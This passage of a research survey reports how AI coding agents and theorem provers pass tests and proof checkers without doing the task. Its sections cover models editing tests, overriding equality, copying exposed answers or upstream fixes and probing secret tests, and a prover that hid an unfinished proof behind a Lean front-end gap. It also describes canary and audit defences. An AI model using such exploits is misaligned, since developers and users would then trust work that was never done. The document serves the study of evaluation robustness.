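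They altered 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to bugs in real software projects. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch passed. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. Any pass is therefore a false acceptance, and the pass rate measures how often a model cheats when there is no honest way to pass.

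Zhong and colleagues tested eight models and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the 349 conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the leading models were close, with GPT-5 cheating on 54 percent, Opus 4.1 on 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 percent. Gaps of this size could be due to chance.

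The models differed more in how they cheated. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79 percent of the time. OpenAI's models also recognised particular test inputs, counted how often a function had been called, and redefined what "equal" means. One test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 replaced the error code with an object that counts as equal to any string, so both checks passed.

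How well a protection works depends on the model. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Opus 4.1, which relied on editing them, but it left other ways of cheating available. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all models but also lowered their scores on the unaltered benchmark.

### Public scores and exposed labels

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a task that can be done honestly but has an easy shortcut. A coding agent has to build a machine-learning model, such as one that classifies plant diseases from photographs. After each round, a simulated user reports the model's score on a public evaluation set and demands a better one. The correct answers for this set are in the agent's working folder. A private set, which the agent never sees, shows whether the model has really improved.

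They ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks, for up to 30 rounds. A language model judged whether an agent had exploited the public answers, mostly by copying them into its predictions or by training on them. On a sample of 214 rounds, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 92 percent of the time, and most of its errors were missed exploits. It found exploitation in 403 of the 1,326 runs and on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but the rates for the separate model families fit 403.)

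Chen and colleagues ranked the agents' capability by their best private scores and calculated its Spearman correlation with exploitation. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all thirty. Both values are statistically significant, although they are based on only 13 agents.

The correlation partly reflects differences between developers. GPT models exploited the answers in 61.0 percent of runs and Claude models in 27.3 percent. Together they account for about 388 of the 403 cases, so the other four agents (three Llama models and DeepSeek R1) exploited the answers in about 4 percent of their runs. All four are older models. Any characteristic that distinguishes them from the newer GPT and Claude models would produce a similar correlation, even if it were unrelated to capability.

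Exploitation also distorts measurements of capability. GPT-5.4 exploited the answers in 97.1 percent of its runs but ranked only slightly above the middle on private scores. Many GPT runs ended soon after the agent reached a perfect public score, so it did little more to build a better model. An agent that copies answers early therefore looks less capable than it is, and Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for the weaker correlation at the end.

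### Copied fixes

In many coding benchmarks, a model can also pass by finding the fix that the project's developers wrote. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, looked for this in three open-weight models on two benchmarks. They counted cases where a model downloaded the newer code, searched the project's history for later changes, or wrote out a fix remembered from training. A copied fix may be fine for a user who only wants the bug fixed, but passing it is a false acceptance when the task is to solve the problem independently, as in a benchmark meant to measure programming ability.

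The table gives results under the standard prompt with internet access. The shares are calculated from the study's percentages of all runs.

| Model | Passed, SWE-bench Multilingual | Share of passes that used a shortcut | Passed, DeepSWE | Share of passes that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 44% | 44.5% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 73% | 65.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 80% | 62.2% | 6% |

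On SWE-bench Multilingual, the share of passes that used a shortcut rises with the model's score. Cheating could produce this pattern by inflating the scores, but the models rank in the same order when the prompt asks for independent solutions. On DeepSWE, the weakest model used shortcuts most. It also attempted them most often, in 89.1 percent of runs, compared with 55.5 percent for GLM, the strongest model there. Three models are too few to support much of a conclusion about models in general, but the relationship between model strength and shortcut use can reverse from one task to another, even for the same models.

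The experiment also distinguishes how often models try to cheat from how often they succeed. Cutting off internet access on SWE-bench Multilingual hardly affected how often the models attempted a shortcut, but it left them fewer opportunities, and the share of runs with a successful shortcut fell from 44–79 percent to 24–34 percent. These numbers are approximate because language models judged the runs, and the three judges were the same models as the three agents. On a sample, the judges agreed with human annotators on 87.8 percent of attempts and 82.3 percent of successes.

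Models often took shortcuts on tasks they could have done without them. Qwen passed with the help of a shortcut in 72.1 percent of its runs, but lost only 12.7 points when told to work independently. A study by Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a similar pattern, according to a software company's blog post (Hyrax, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Those runs accounted for about 55 points of its score of 87.1, but the score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

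### Instructions and exits

In these studies, the wording of the prompt mattered more than most differences between models. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The model could not do both, so one that passed the tests was still following part of its instructions. The next prompt did not ask the model to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strictest wording. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems.

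The strict prompt worked less well on the SWE-bench tasks, where it reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the model end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention was more effective. With this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Whether GPT-5, the stronger model, cheated more than o3 depended on the test and its conditions. GPT-5 cheated slightly more on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but slightly less once both models could ask for help, and far less on LiveCodeBench with the strict prompt.

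Chen and colleagues tested how instructions affected four of their most capable agents on three tasks, running each agent once per task under each prompt. All 12 runs exploited the public answers under the default prompt. Nine still did so when the prompt described those answers as part of a held-out test set, and one did when the prompt prohibited using them. In one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the prompt, decided not to train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. Pressure from the user also mattered. By round five, 3 of 12 runs had exploited the answers with mild encouragement, 9 with insistent demands, and 5 with abusive messages. These counts are small, and exploitation did not rise steadily with pressure.

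Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to work only from the code provided and not to use later versions or remembered fixes. Attempted shortcuts fell from 59–91 percent of runs to 9–14 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 55–89 percent to 1–10 percent on DeepSWE. The standard prompt had neither allowed nor forbidden such methods, so part of what these studies count as cheating may be a reasonable reading of incomplete instructions. Incomplete instructions cannot explain the SWE-bench results in ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 passed more than half of the conflicting tasks even though its prompt included an instruction to stop.

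### How far cheating moves a score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the same problem when it tried to measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Programs and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

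Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
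| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and outputs. The estimates vary so much because few tasks are long enough to determine the upper end of the curve. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of these long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

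Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that might have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. By this measure, Sol cheats unusually often without being unusually capable, but the measure lowers the score of any model that cheats a lot.

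### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can be too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently. According to a summary by Useful Machines, some tests rejected correct programs, and 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark.

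By July, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The software company Faros reports in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* that the most common fault is hidden tests that are stricter than the task description. For example, a test might require a class name that the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem its own way then fails, while one that copies the developers' fix passes because it also copies the name.

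False rejections therefore make exploits relatively more rewarding. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of 100 tasks independently, and a copied fix always passes. If the tests accept every correct solution, independent work passes 80 times and copying passes 100 times. If the tests for 30 of the tasks accept only the developers' own version, independent work passes on 80 percent of the other 70, or 56 times, while copying still passes 100 times. If the tests also serve as the reward in training, only copying is rewarded on those 30 tasks. ImpossibleBench is the extreme case, because its altered tests reject every correct program.

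The problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of their failures falls on faulty tasks. On the same benchmark of 70 sound tasks and 30 faulty ones, a weak model that solves 30 percent of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones fails 79 times, and 38 percent of those failures are on faulty tasks. A strong model that solves 95 percent of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones fails about 34 times, and 90 percent of those failures are on faulty tasks. If both models turn to exploits when honest attempts fail, the strong one will do so mainly where the tests are wrong. Zhong and colleagues have some evidence that failure encourages cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent.

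High scores on a faulty benchmark are also suspicious. If 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 17 points of Opus 4.8's score of 87.1 must come from broken tasks. A model can pass some of these honestly, for instance by guessing what a vague description meant. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the project history.

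### Tests written by stronger models

A developer without a good test suite may ask a model to write one, and a better model can also write a better checker. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TestSuiteBench* with 165 open-source applications. For each application, they prepared a detailed description and an average of 74 faulty versions, each designed to violate a single requirement. The models wrote tests from the description alone. Separately, the models wrote the application itself, which the researchers checked with an existing test suite.

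| Model | Faulty versions caught by the model's tests | Existing tests passed by the model's program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The models that wrote better programs generally wrote better tests too, but a program with a planted fault still had a 44.5 percent chance of passing the tests written by Opus 5. Sol's tests caught 31.3 percent of the faults at low reasoning effort and 46.5 percent at the highest setting. The planted faults stand in for ordinary mistakes, so the results do not show how these tests would perform against a model trying to exploit them.

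### What else varies with capability

A correlation between capability and cheating would not be enough to support the idea that better models defeat a fixed checker more often, because the models also differ in other ways, most obviously in their training. A developer may train one model to respect the user's intention and another on faulty tests that reward shortcuts. In ImpossibleBench, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, but in the study by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.6, one of the newest Claude models, exploited the public answers more than any other Claude model.

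The amount of reasoning also matters. On the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low effort and 84 at high effort, with the same weights. Zhong and colleagues set their reasoning models to medium effort or a fixed number of tokens, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show whether the ranking would hold at other settings.

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were easier in their original form. They suggest that a model has to understand the code before it can cheat successfully. In the training experiment by Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, exploits appeared only on problems that the model rarely solved. The two findings are compatible because an easy task normally has an honest solution that gets rewarded, and ImpossibleBench removes that solution.

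For the same reason, a model's cheating rate on impossible tasks is not a measure of how many of its accepted outputs are wrong in ordinary use. In an invented example, 5 percent of a company's tasks have contradictory tests and the rest are sound, and the models cheat only on the contradictory ones. A weaker model solves 50 percent of the sound tasks and cheats on 30 percent of the contradictory ones, so 3.1 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. A stronger model solves 80 percent and cheats on 54 percent, almost twice the weaker model's rate, but only 3.4 percent of its accepted programs are wrong, so they are nearly as reliable.

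A better comparison would use models of several sizes trained in the same way, with the same prompt, effort and access to the tests. It would measure capability on separate tasks where cheating cannot affect the score, and count right and wrong acceptances on both ordinary and impossible tasks. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

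## Cases of provers and code generators that passed verification without doing the task

The comparisons above mostly used program tests, which never cover every case. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but in 2025 a language model got unfinished proofs past a harness built on Lean. Its developers mistook the results for a new mathematical skill.

### A surprising result on PutnamBench

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduced two provers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both can write a Lean proof directly or reason at length in ordinary language first. Their training used Lean to check proofs at two stages. In the first, expert iteration, the current model attempted problems that earlier versions had not solved, and the proofs Lean accepted became training data for the next version. The second was reinforcement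 learning, in which the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems at every step. The 7B model was trained on outputs the 671B model had produced during this second stage, and then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning.

One benchmark was PutnamBench, which formalizes problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The 671B model solved 49 of its 658 problems. Unexpectedly, the 7B model, in its non-reasoning mode, solved 13 that the larger model had not, raising the combined total to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as "skill discovery by reinforcement learning". They noticed that the 7B model often used two library items about cardinal numbers, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which were absent from the larger model's proofs.

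The table compares the results on PutnamBench with those on ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, at 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Model and mode | ProofNet, share solved | PutnamBench, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, proof only | 24.7% | 23 |
| 7B, reasoning first | 29.6% | 11 |
| 671B, proof only | 31.2% | 16 |
| 671B, reasoning first | 37.1% | 49 |

On ProofNet, both size and reasoning help. On PutnamBench the pattern reversed, which in hindsight was a warning sign. The 7B model did twice as well without reasoning as with it, and it beat the 671B model when neither used reasoning.

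### What the proofs contained

The paper's appendix includes two of the 7B model's Putnam proofs. The first concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. If the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. In outline, the model's argument is:

```
a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b)     by simp
_     ≤ Cardinal.toNat n           by apply?
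_     = n                          by simp
```

`Cardinal.toNat` turns a cardinal number, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into an ordinary whole number. The first and last lines only convert back and forth, so the middle line restates the whole theorem. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, without which the claim is false. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s contains a 2 × 2 block of 1s, which has 4 entries, more than the theorem's limit of 2.

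The middle line depends on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and suggests them. If no suggestion finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This spares users an error about a goal they are still working on.

Lean users found the problem within about a day. On 30 April, Jiang (2025) started a discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the record. On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out there that both proofs in the appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who suspected a hidden `sorry`.

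The users also searched DeepSeek's published solutions to MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, many of them from school competitions and olympiads. They found `apply?` in one solution, to the theorem that if *n* non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least *n*. The theorem is true and follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which the model stated as an intermediate step and tried to prove with `apply?`. But Thomas Zhu noted in a related discussion that the model had written the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, which makes it 0 when m = 2. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 1, so if both numbers are 0, the step becomes 0 ≥ 1 and cannot be proved.

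### How Lean's front end hid the gap

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) summarised the users' findings on 5 May. DeepSeek seemed to have checked its proofs only with the Lean REPL, a program that accepts Lean code and returns Lean's messages. All the experiments used Lean 4.9.0. In that version, when a proof combined `apply?` with a jump between type levels, the front end did not report the `sorry`, add the theorem to the environment (Lean's record of accepted definitions and theorems), or send the proof to the kernel. With no problem reported, the harness counted the theorem as proved.

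Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and mentioning a cardinal number introduces a universe that does not appear in the theorem's statement. The exploit depended on combining cardinals with `apply?`, because Lean 4.9.0 still gave its usual warning when someone tried to prove `False` with `apply?` alone. This may explain why the model did not use `apply?` everywhere, which had puzzled Rute. Another participant suggested that training had not gone on long enough.

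The fault also hid other errors. Pietro Monticone reported in Jiang's thread that the first Putnam proof would not compile even with an ordinary `sorry` in place of `apply?`, because the calculation around it was invalid. The second proof had an error in the line before `apply?`.

Early accounts overstated what the model had found. Rute first suggested that it had also defeated `#print axioms`, the command that lists a theorem's axioms, and he called the fault a soundness bug. He withdrew that term after Patrick Massot objected that it applies only to faults in the kernel, which had worked correctly. The fault in `#print axioms` was a separate one that Zhu had found while investigating the MiniF2F proof. In a test version of Lean 4.19.0, the command reported no axioms for one proof of `False` that used `sorry`. Lean 4.18.0 reported the `sorry` correctly, so the fault was probably too recent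 to have affected DeepSeek's experiments.

### Which checks would have worked

Rute's summary goes through the tools that DeepSeek could have used:

| Check | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|
| `lake build`, which compiles a whole project | No |
| `#print axioms` | Yes, because it complains that the theorem does not exist |
| `lean4checker`, which replays compiled proofs through the kernel | Not alone, because the bad theorem was never exported |

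`lean4checker` is usually the strictest of the three, but it checks only the theorems it receives. If the front end drops a theorem that contains an error, the file can still pass. A harness therefore also has to confirm that the expected theorem is present, with the expected statement. Rute recommended an existing autograder that compares a submission with a reference file, and Lean's newer comparator tool does the same.

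*Prover Agent* (2025) describes a later proving system that uses `lake build` instead of the REPL and adds a separate check for the `apply?` problem. According to Rute, switching to `lake build` alone would not have been enough. The Prover Agent researchers also reran a competing prover's experiments to get reliable numbers, so faulty harnesses caused extra work for other groups.

### The corrected results

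The Lean users confirmed three bad proofs, one from MiniF2F and two from PutnamBench. The MiniF2F problem is in the benchmark's validation half, so discounting its proof lowers DeepSeek's validation score from 222 to 221 out of 244 and leaves the test score of 88.9 percent unchanged. The effect on PutnamBench was harder to judge because DeepSeek had not yet published its solutions to that benchmark. It had sent them to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the leaderboard, and he said verifying so many would take time.

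*Prover Agent* uses the results from the second version of DeepSeek's paper and reports that the problem is fixed in that version. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a competing prover, says the 671B model solved 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. The two confirmed Putnam proofs cannot explain the difference, because they came from the 7B model and the original 49 counted only the 671B model's solutions.

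### Why the smaller model found it

The larger model did not find the loophole, although it was much better at proving theorems. The exploit needed only a search command and a detour through cardinal numbers, which is far easier than solving a Putnam problem. As in the earlier step-count example, an exploit that is easier than the task is most harmful when the model is weak.

Size may not be the cause, however. The two models were also trained differently, and the paper does not show when the 7B model began using the exploit. An accepted example could have entered the training data during expert iteration, or reinforcement learning could have made a rare accident common. It is also unclear which model wrote the bad MiniF2F proof, because Rute attributes only the two Putnam proofs to the 7B model. The case is good evidence that a weaker prover can find a loophole that a stronger one misses,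 but one pair of models is not enough to show a trend.

### The same exploit under heavier search

More than a year later, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that the 7B model still produced such proofs. They compared plain sampling with a form of tree search, without training the provers further. In the tree search, a model proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, attempts complete Lean proofs based on each step, and uses the results to decide which steps to explore further. A step's score depends partly on the share of attempts that pass Lean.

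Their harness compiled each proof and scanned it for `sorry`. The scan missed the exploit because the file contained only `apply?`, which inserts `sorry` during compilation. They also ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. Their version of Lean, 4.15.0, kept the theorem in the environment, so the command could list the axiom directly.

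The table gives the results on 659 PutnamBench problems. The last column is the share of accepted solutions that the audit removed.

| Prover and method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| DeepSeek 7B, plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| DeepSeek 7B, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
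| DeepSeek 7B, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Goedel 8B, plain sampling | 32 | 18 | 18 | 0% |
| Goedel 8B, plain sampling | 128 | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Goedel 8B, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 | 0% |
| Goedel 8B, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 | 0% |

With plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five accepted solutions for DeepSeek, four of which were exploits. This fits the earlier calculation for a mixture of tasks, in which extra attempts go mostly to problems the model cannot solve. Tree search produced more honest solutions and more exploits, so at 128 attempts the share of solutions removed was about the same as with plain sampling. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the extra exploits to tree search itself, and each count comes from a single run. Still, a search that favours steps whose proofs pass will also favour steps where an exploit passes.

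Without the audit, the exploit would have reversed the ranking of the two provers. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appears to solve 44 problems and Goedel's 36, but after the audit DeepSeek's score drops to 25 and Goedel's stays at 36. The two models are about the same size, yet no proofs from Goedel's model or from Kimina-Prover, a third audited model, depended on `sorryAx`. The tendency to use this exploit therefore seems to depend more on a model's training than on its size or skill.

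Skill did matter on unfamiliar material. On a set of 200 graduate-level physics problems, DeepSeek's model wrote exploit-like proofs for only one problem, and none of them compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it did not know the physics well enough to write the Lean code around the exploit. If it had known more physics, it might therefore have passed the checker more often with exploits as well as with real solutions.

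### Native computation in Kimina-Prover's solutions

A model can also pass by using a documented feature that the checker's users do not want to trust. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, the Lean user GasStationManager (2025) ran the checking tool SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published MiniF2F solutions. All passed except eleven that used `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Another user remarked that the tactic seemed fairly common in Kimina's models, and earlier discussions had noted it in solutions to CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark.

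These eleven solutions are probably not fake proofs. GasStationManager used OpenAI's o3 to examine one, and o3's output described the tactic as only counting the elements of a small set. Whether accepting such a solution is a false acceptance depends on the task. A user who wants to know whether a competition answer is right may accept the compiler's calculation, but a benchmark that requires proofs checked entirely by the kernel should reject the solution.

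Vamshi and Yang removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, so their clean result for Kimina-Prover does not cover the `native_decide` tactic. GasStationManager thought it might be reasonable to allow this tactic at the start of training if developers know the risks. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained with reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward, and they recommend including the strictest available checks in the reward.

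### Rates, undetected cases and intent

Exploits are reported only when someone notices them, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often they occur. People found the DeepSeek exploit partly by luck, because the researchers had chosen two of the bad proofs as examples of the model's new skill, and `apply?` is easy for a Lean user to spot. An exploit spread over hundreds of lines of valid code might have gone unnoticed. Even a deliberate search can fail. When Auguste Poiroux first checked all of DeepSeek's MiniF2F solutions, he reported no problems, because his tool relied on a warning that Lean 4.9.0 had failed to give.

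Vamshi and Yang ran the axiom report on every accepted proof, so they could calculate percentages for `sorryAx`. A systematic audit can measure rates only for failures it can detect, so these percentages cover only one family of exploits. All the affected proofs came from one model on one benchmark.

The records also contain little evidence about intent. Poiroux speculated that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use `apply?` to flood Lean's output and hide earlier errors. Zhu had said earlier in the thread that this kind of cheating is common in reinforcement learning, and that a model only has to write `apply?` once to find the exploit. Reasoning traces might have helped settle the question, but the model produced the 13 surprising Putnam solutions in the mode where it writes a proof without reasoning first.

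Agents that act over many steps leave more evidence. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR examined their behaviour and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Known-false theorems as alarms

The DeepSeek case led to a disagreement about whether such exploits will keep appearing. On 10 May 2025, GasStationManager argued that recent provers all receive their rewards directly from a proof checker, so enough exploration will find any flaw in the checker, and training will reinforce whatever exploits it. Developers would then have to keep repairing one flaw after another. He accepted that better checkers were necessary but thought training should also be designed on the assumption that the checker has bugs.

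He first proposed putting theorems known to be false into the training set. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. If a proof of a false theorem passes, the checker must be faulty. Developers could also include both a theorem and its negation without knowing which is true, because the checker should never accept both.

How well the alarm works depends on how often the model uses the exploit on these theorems. Suppose a training run includes 100 of them and makes 32 independent attempts at each. If one attempt in a thousand contains an exploit that passes, the probability of at least one alarm is

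1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

If only one attempt in a million does, the probability is 0.3 percent. The method is therefore most useful against exploits that have started to spread. It also detects only exploits that work on false theorems, so it would miss a correct proof of a badly written statement.

Jason Rute compared the idea to the soundness tests in competitions for automated theorem provers, but expected it to be harder with language models. A model may not seriously attempt an obviously false theorem, so the false theorems would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model caught this way, they may select models that exploit the checker but avoid the traps.

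If accepted proofs of false theorems earn the usual reward, training on them reinforces only exploits. It would be safer to run the checker on attempts at these theorems, report any acceptance to the developers, and give no reward.

His second proposal was to have another language model read accepted proofs without access to Lean. He tried this on the bad MiniF2F proof with o3 and Claude Opus 4, both leading models at the time. Both pointed to the `apply?` line. But Zhu found that o3 also reported errors that did not exist, and both models rejected a different proof that Lean had accepted. When GasStationManager asked them to judge only the intermediate claims, both approved the outline of the bad proof, including the inequality that is false as written. A language model could therefore supplement the checker by reading proofs, but these two were too unreliable to replace it.

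### Whether a small checker can end the arms race

Rute questioned whether there would always be more bugs to exploit. He argued that if provers had to get past a small amount of heavily inspected code, little would be left to attack. Independent checkers, translations into other logics and a formally verified kernel could reduce the risk further. He thought that DeepSeek had trusted the Lean front end too much, and that the existing kernel tool lacked two standard functions, one to check axioms and one to compare the submitted theorem with the original. He proposed adding both. Training could use a fast version of the checker, with periodic runs of a more thorough one, and the community would recognise only results that had passed the thorough version. Only a real kernel bug or something equally ingenious would then get through.

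GasStationManager agreed that this might be enough for now, as long as people trust only the kernel and the standard axioms. But users who rely on `native_decide`, or who want guarantees about programs that actually run, must also trust the much larger compiler. He also considered future AI systems smarter than people, whose work people could trust only through formal verification. He argued that current training rewards a model for breaking the proof checker and does not notify anyone when it succeeds. Rute called these worries fair and added that most things in the world cannot be formally verified anyway.

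Their disagreement is partly about how much software has to be trusted. Rute's plan leaves the proposer very little to exploit when it proves a correctly stated theorem, but when it writes a program, the compiler and everything else needed to run it remain exposed. In the 2026 audit, a command that already existed in 2025 removed every proof that depended on `sorryAx`, which supports his view that simple standards would stop most known exploits. But a research harness that only compiled proofs and scanned them for `sorry` had accepted those proofs more than a year after the exploit became public.

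## Searches for flaws in proof assistants themselves

Jason Rute expected that once developers checked their provers' output properly, only a real kernel bug or something equally ingenious would let a false proof through. In 2026, several people used language models to look for such bugs and found some in both Rocq and Lean. One false proof passed two separately written Lean kernels.

### Why one proof of False is enough

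`False` is the proposition that has no proof, so a checker that accepts a proof of it has a bug, unless someone has added a bad axiom. A checker that accepts a proof of `False` will also accept a proof of any other proposition. Suppose it accepts proofs of both P and not P, which together amount to a proof of `False`. From P it follows that "P or Q" is true, whatever Q is. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Q can be Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation, or the claim that a program is secure.

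Someone who has a proof of `False` can use it to prove any theorem by adding one more step. Most wrong programs in Zhang's training experiment each passed the tests for only one task, but a kernel exploit works on all tasks, including those with no valid solution. The earlier proof that 2 = 5 relied on an added axiom, which the axiom report lists. A proof that exploits a kernel bug may need no extra axiom, in which case the report shows nothing unusual.

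`False` is also a convenient target for an automatic search, because the searcher only has to submit attempted proofs of it and see whether the checker accepts one without extra axioms. The searcher doesn't need to know what a program is meant to do, as it would when testing whether the program fulfils its purpose. A language model can try thousands of ideas this way and get a clear answer on each.

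### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

Almost every widely used proof assistant has been unsound in some version. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges its past soundness bugs in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, and does not rule out that someone will find another tomorrow. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 74 closed and 9 open reports labelled "false" for Agda, a proof assistant popular with type theorists. Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly because Rocq, then called Coq, kept having soundness bugs where its many features interacted. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history.

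In March 2026, Stérin directed Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False`. With about 72 hours of compute and hints from experts, the model produced seven in Rocq. People had previously found bugs that allow such proofs about once a year, but that rate depended on how hard they looked as well as on how many bugs there were. The seven bugs were already in the code, and the experiment made them much easier to find.

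The same effort produced no proof of `False` in Lean's official kernel. This is some evidence that Lean's kernel was the harder target, but the hints for Rocq were more precise. The result applies only to that model and that amount of effort.

### Kernel bugs in Lean from July to September

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False` or of any other theorem. A metaprogram is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file and can construct definitions and proofs. The malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already get a bad proof accepted by cruder means, so the bug gave attackers no new capability. It also did not affect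 Comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs.

The next bug involved a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

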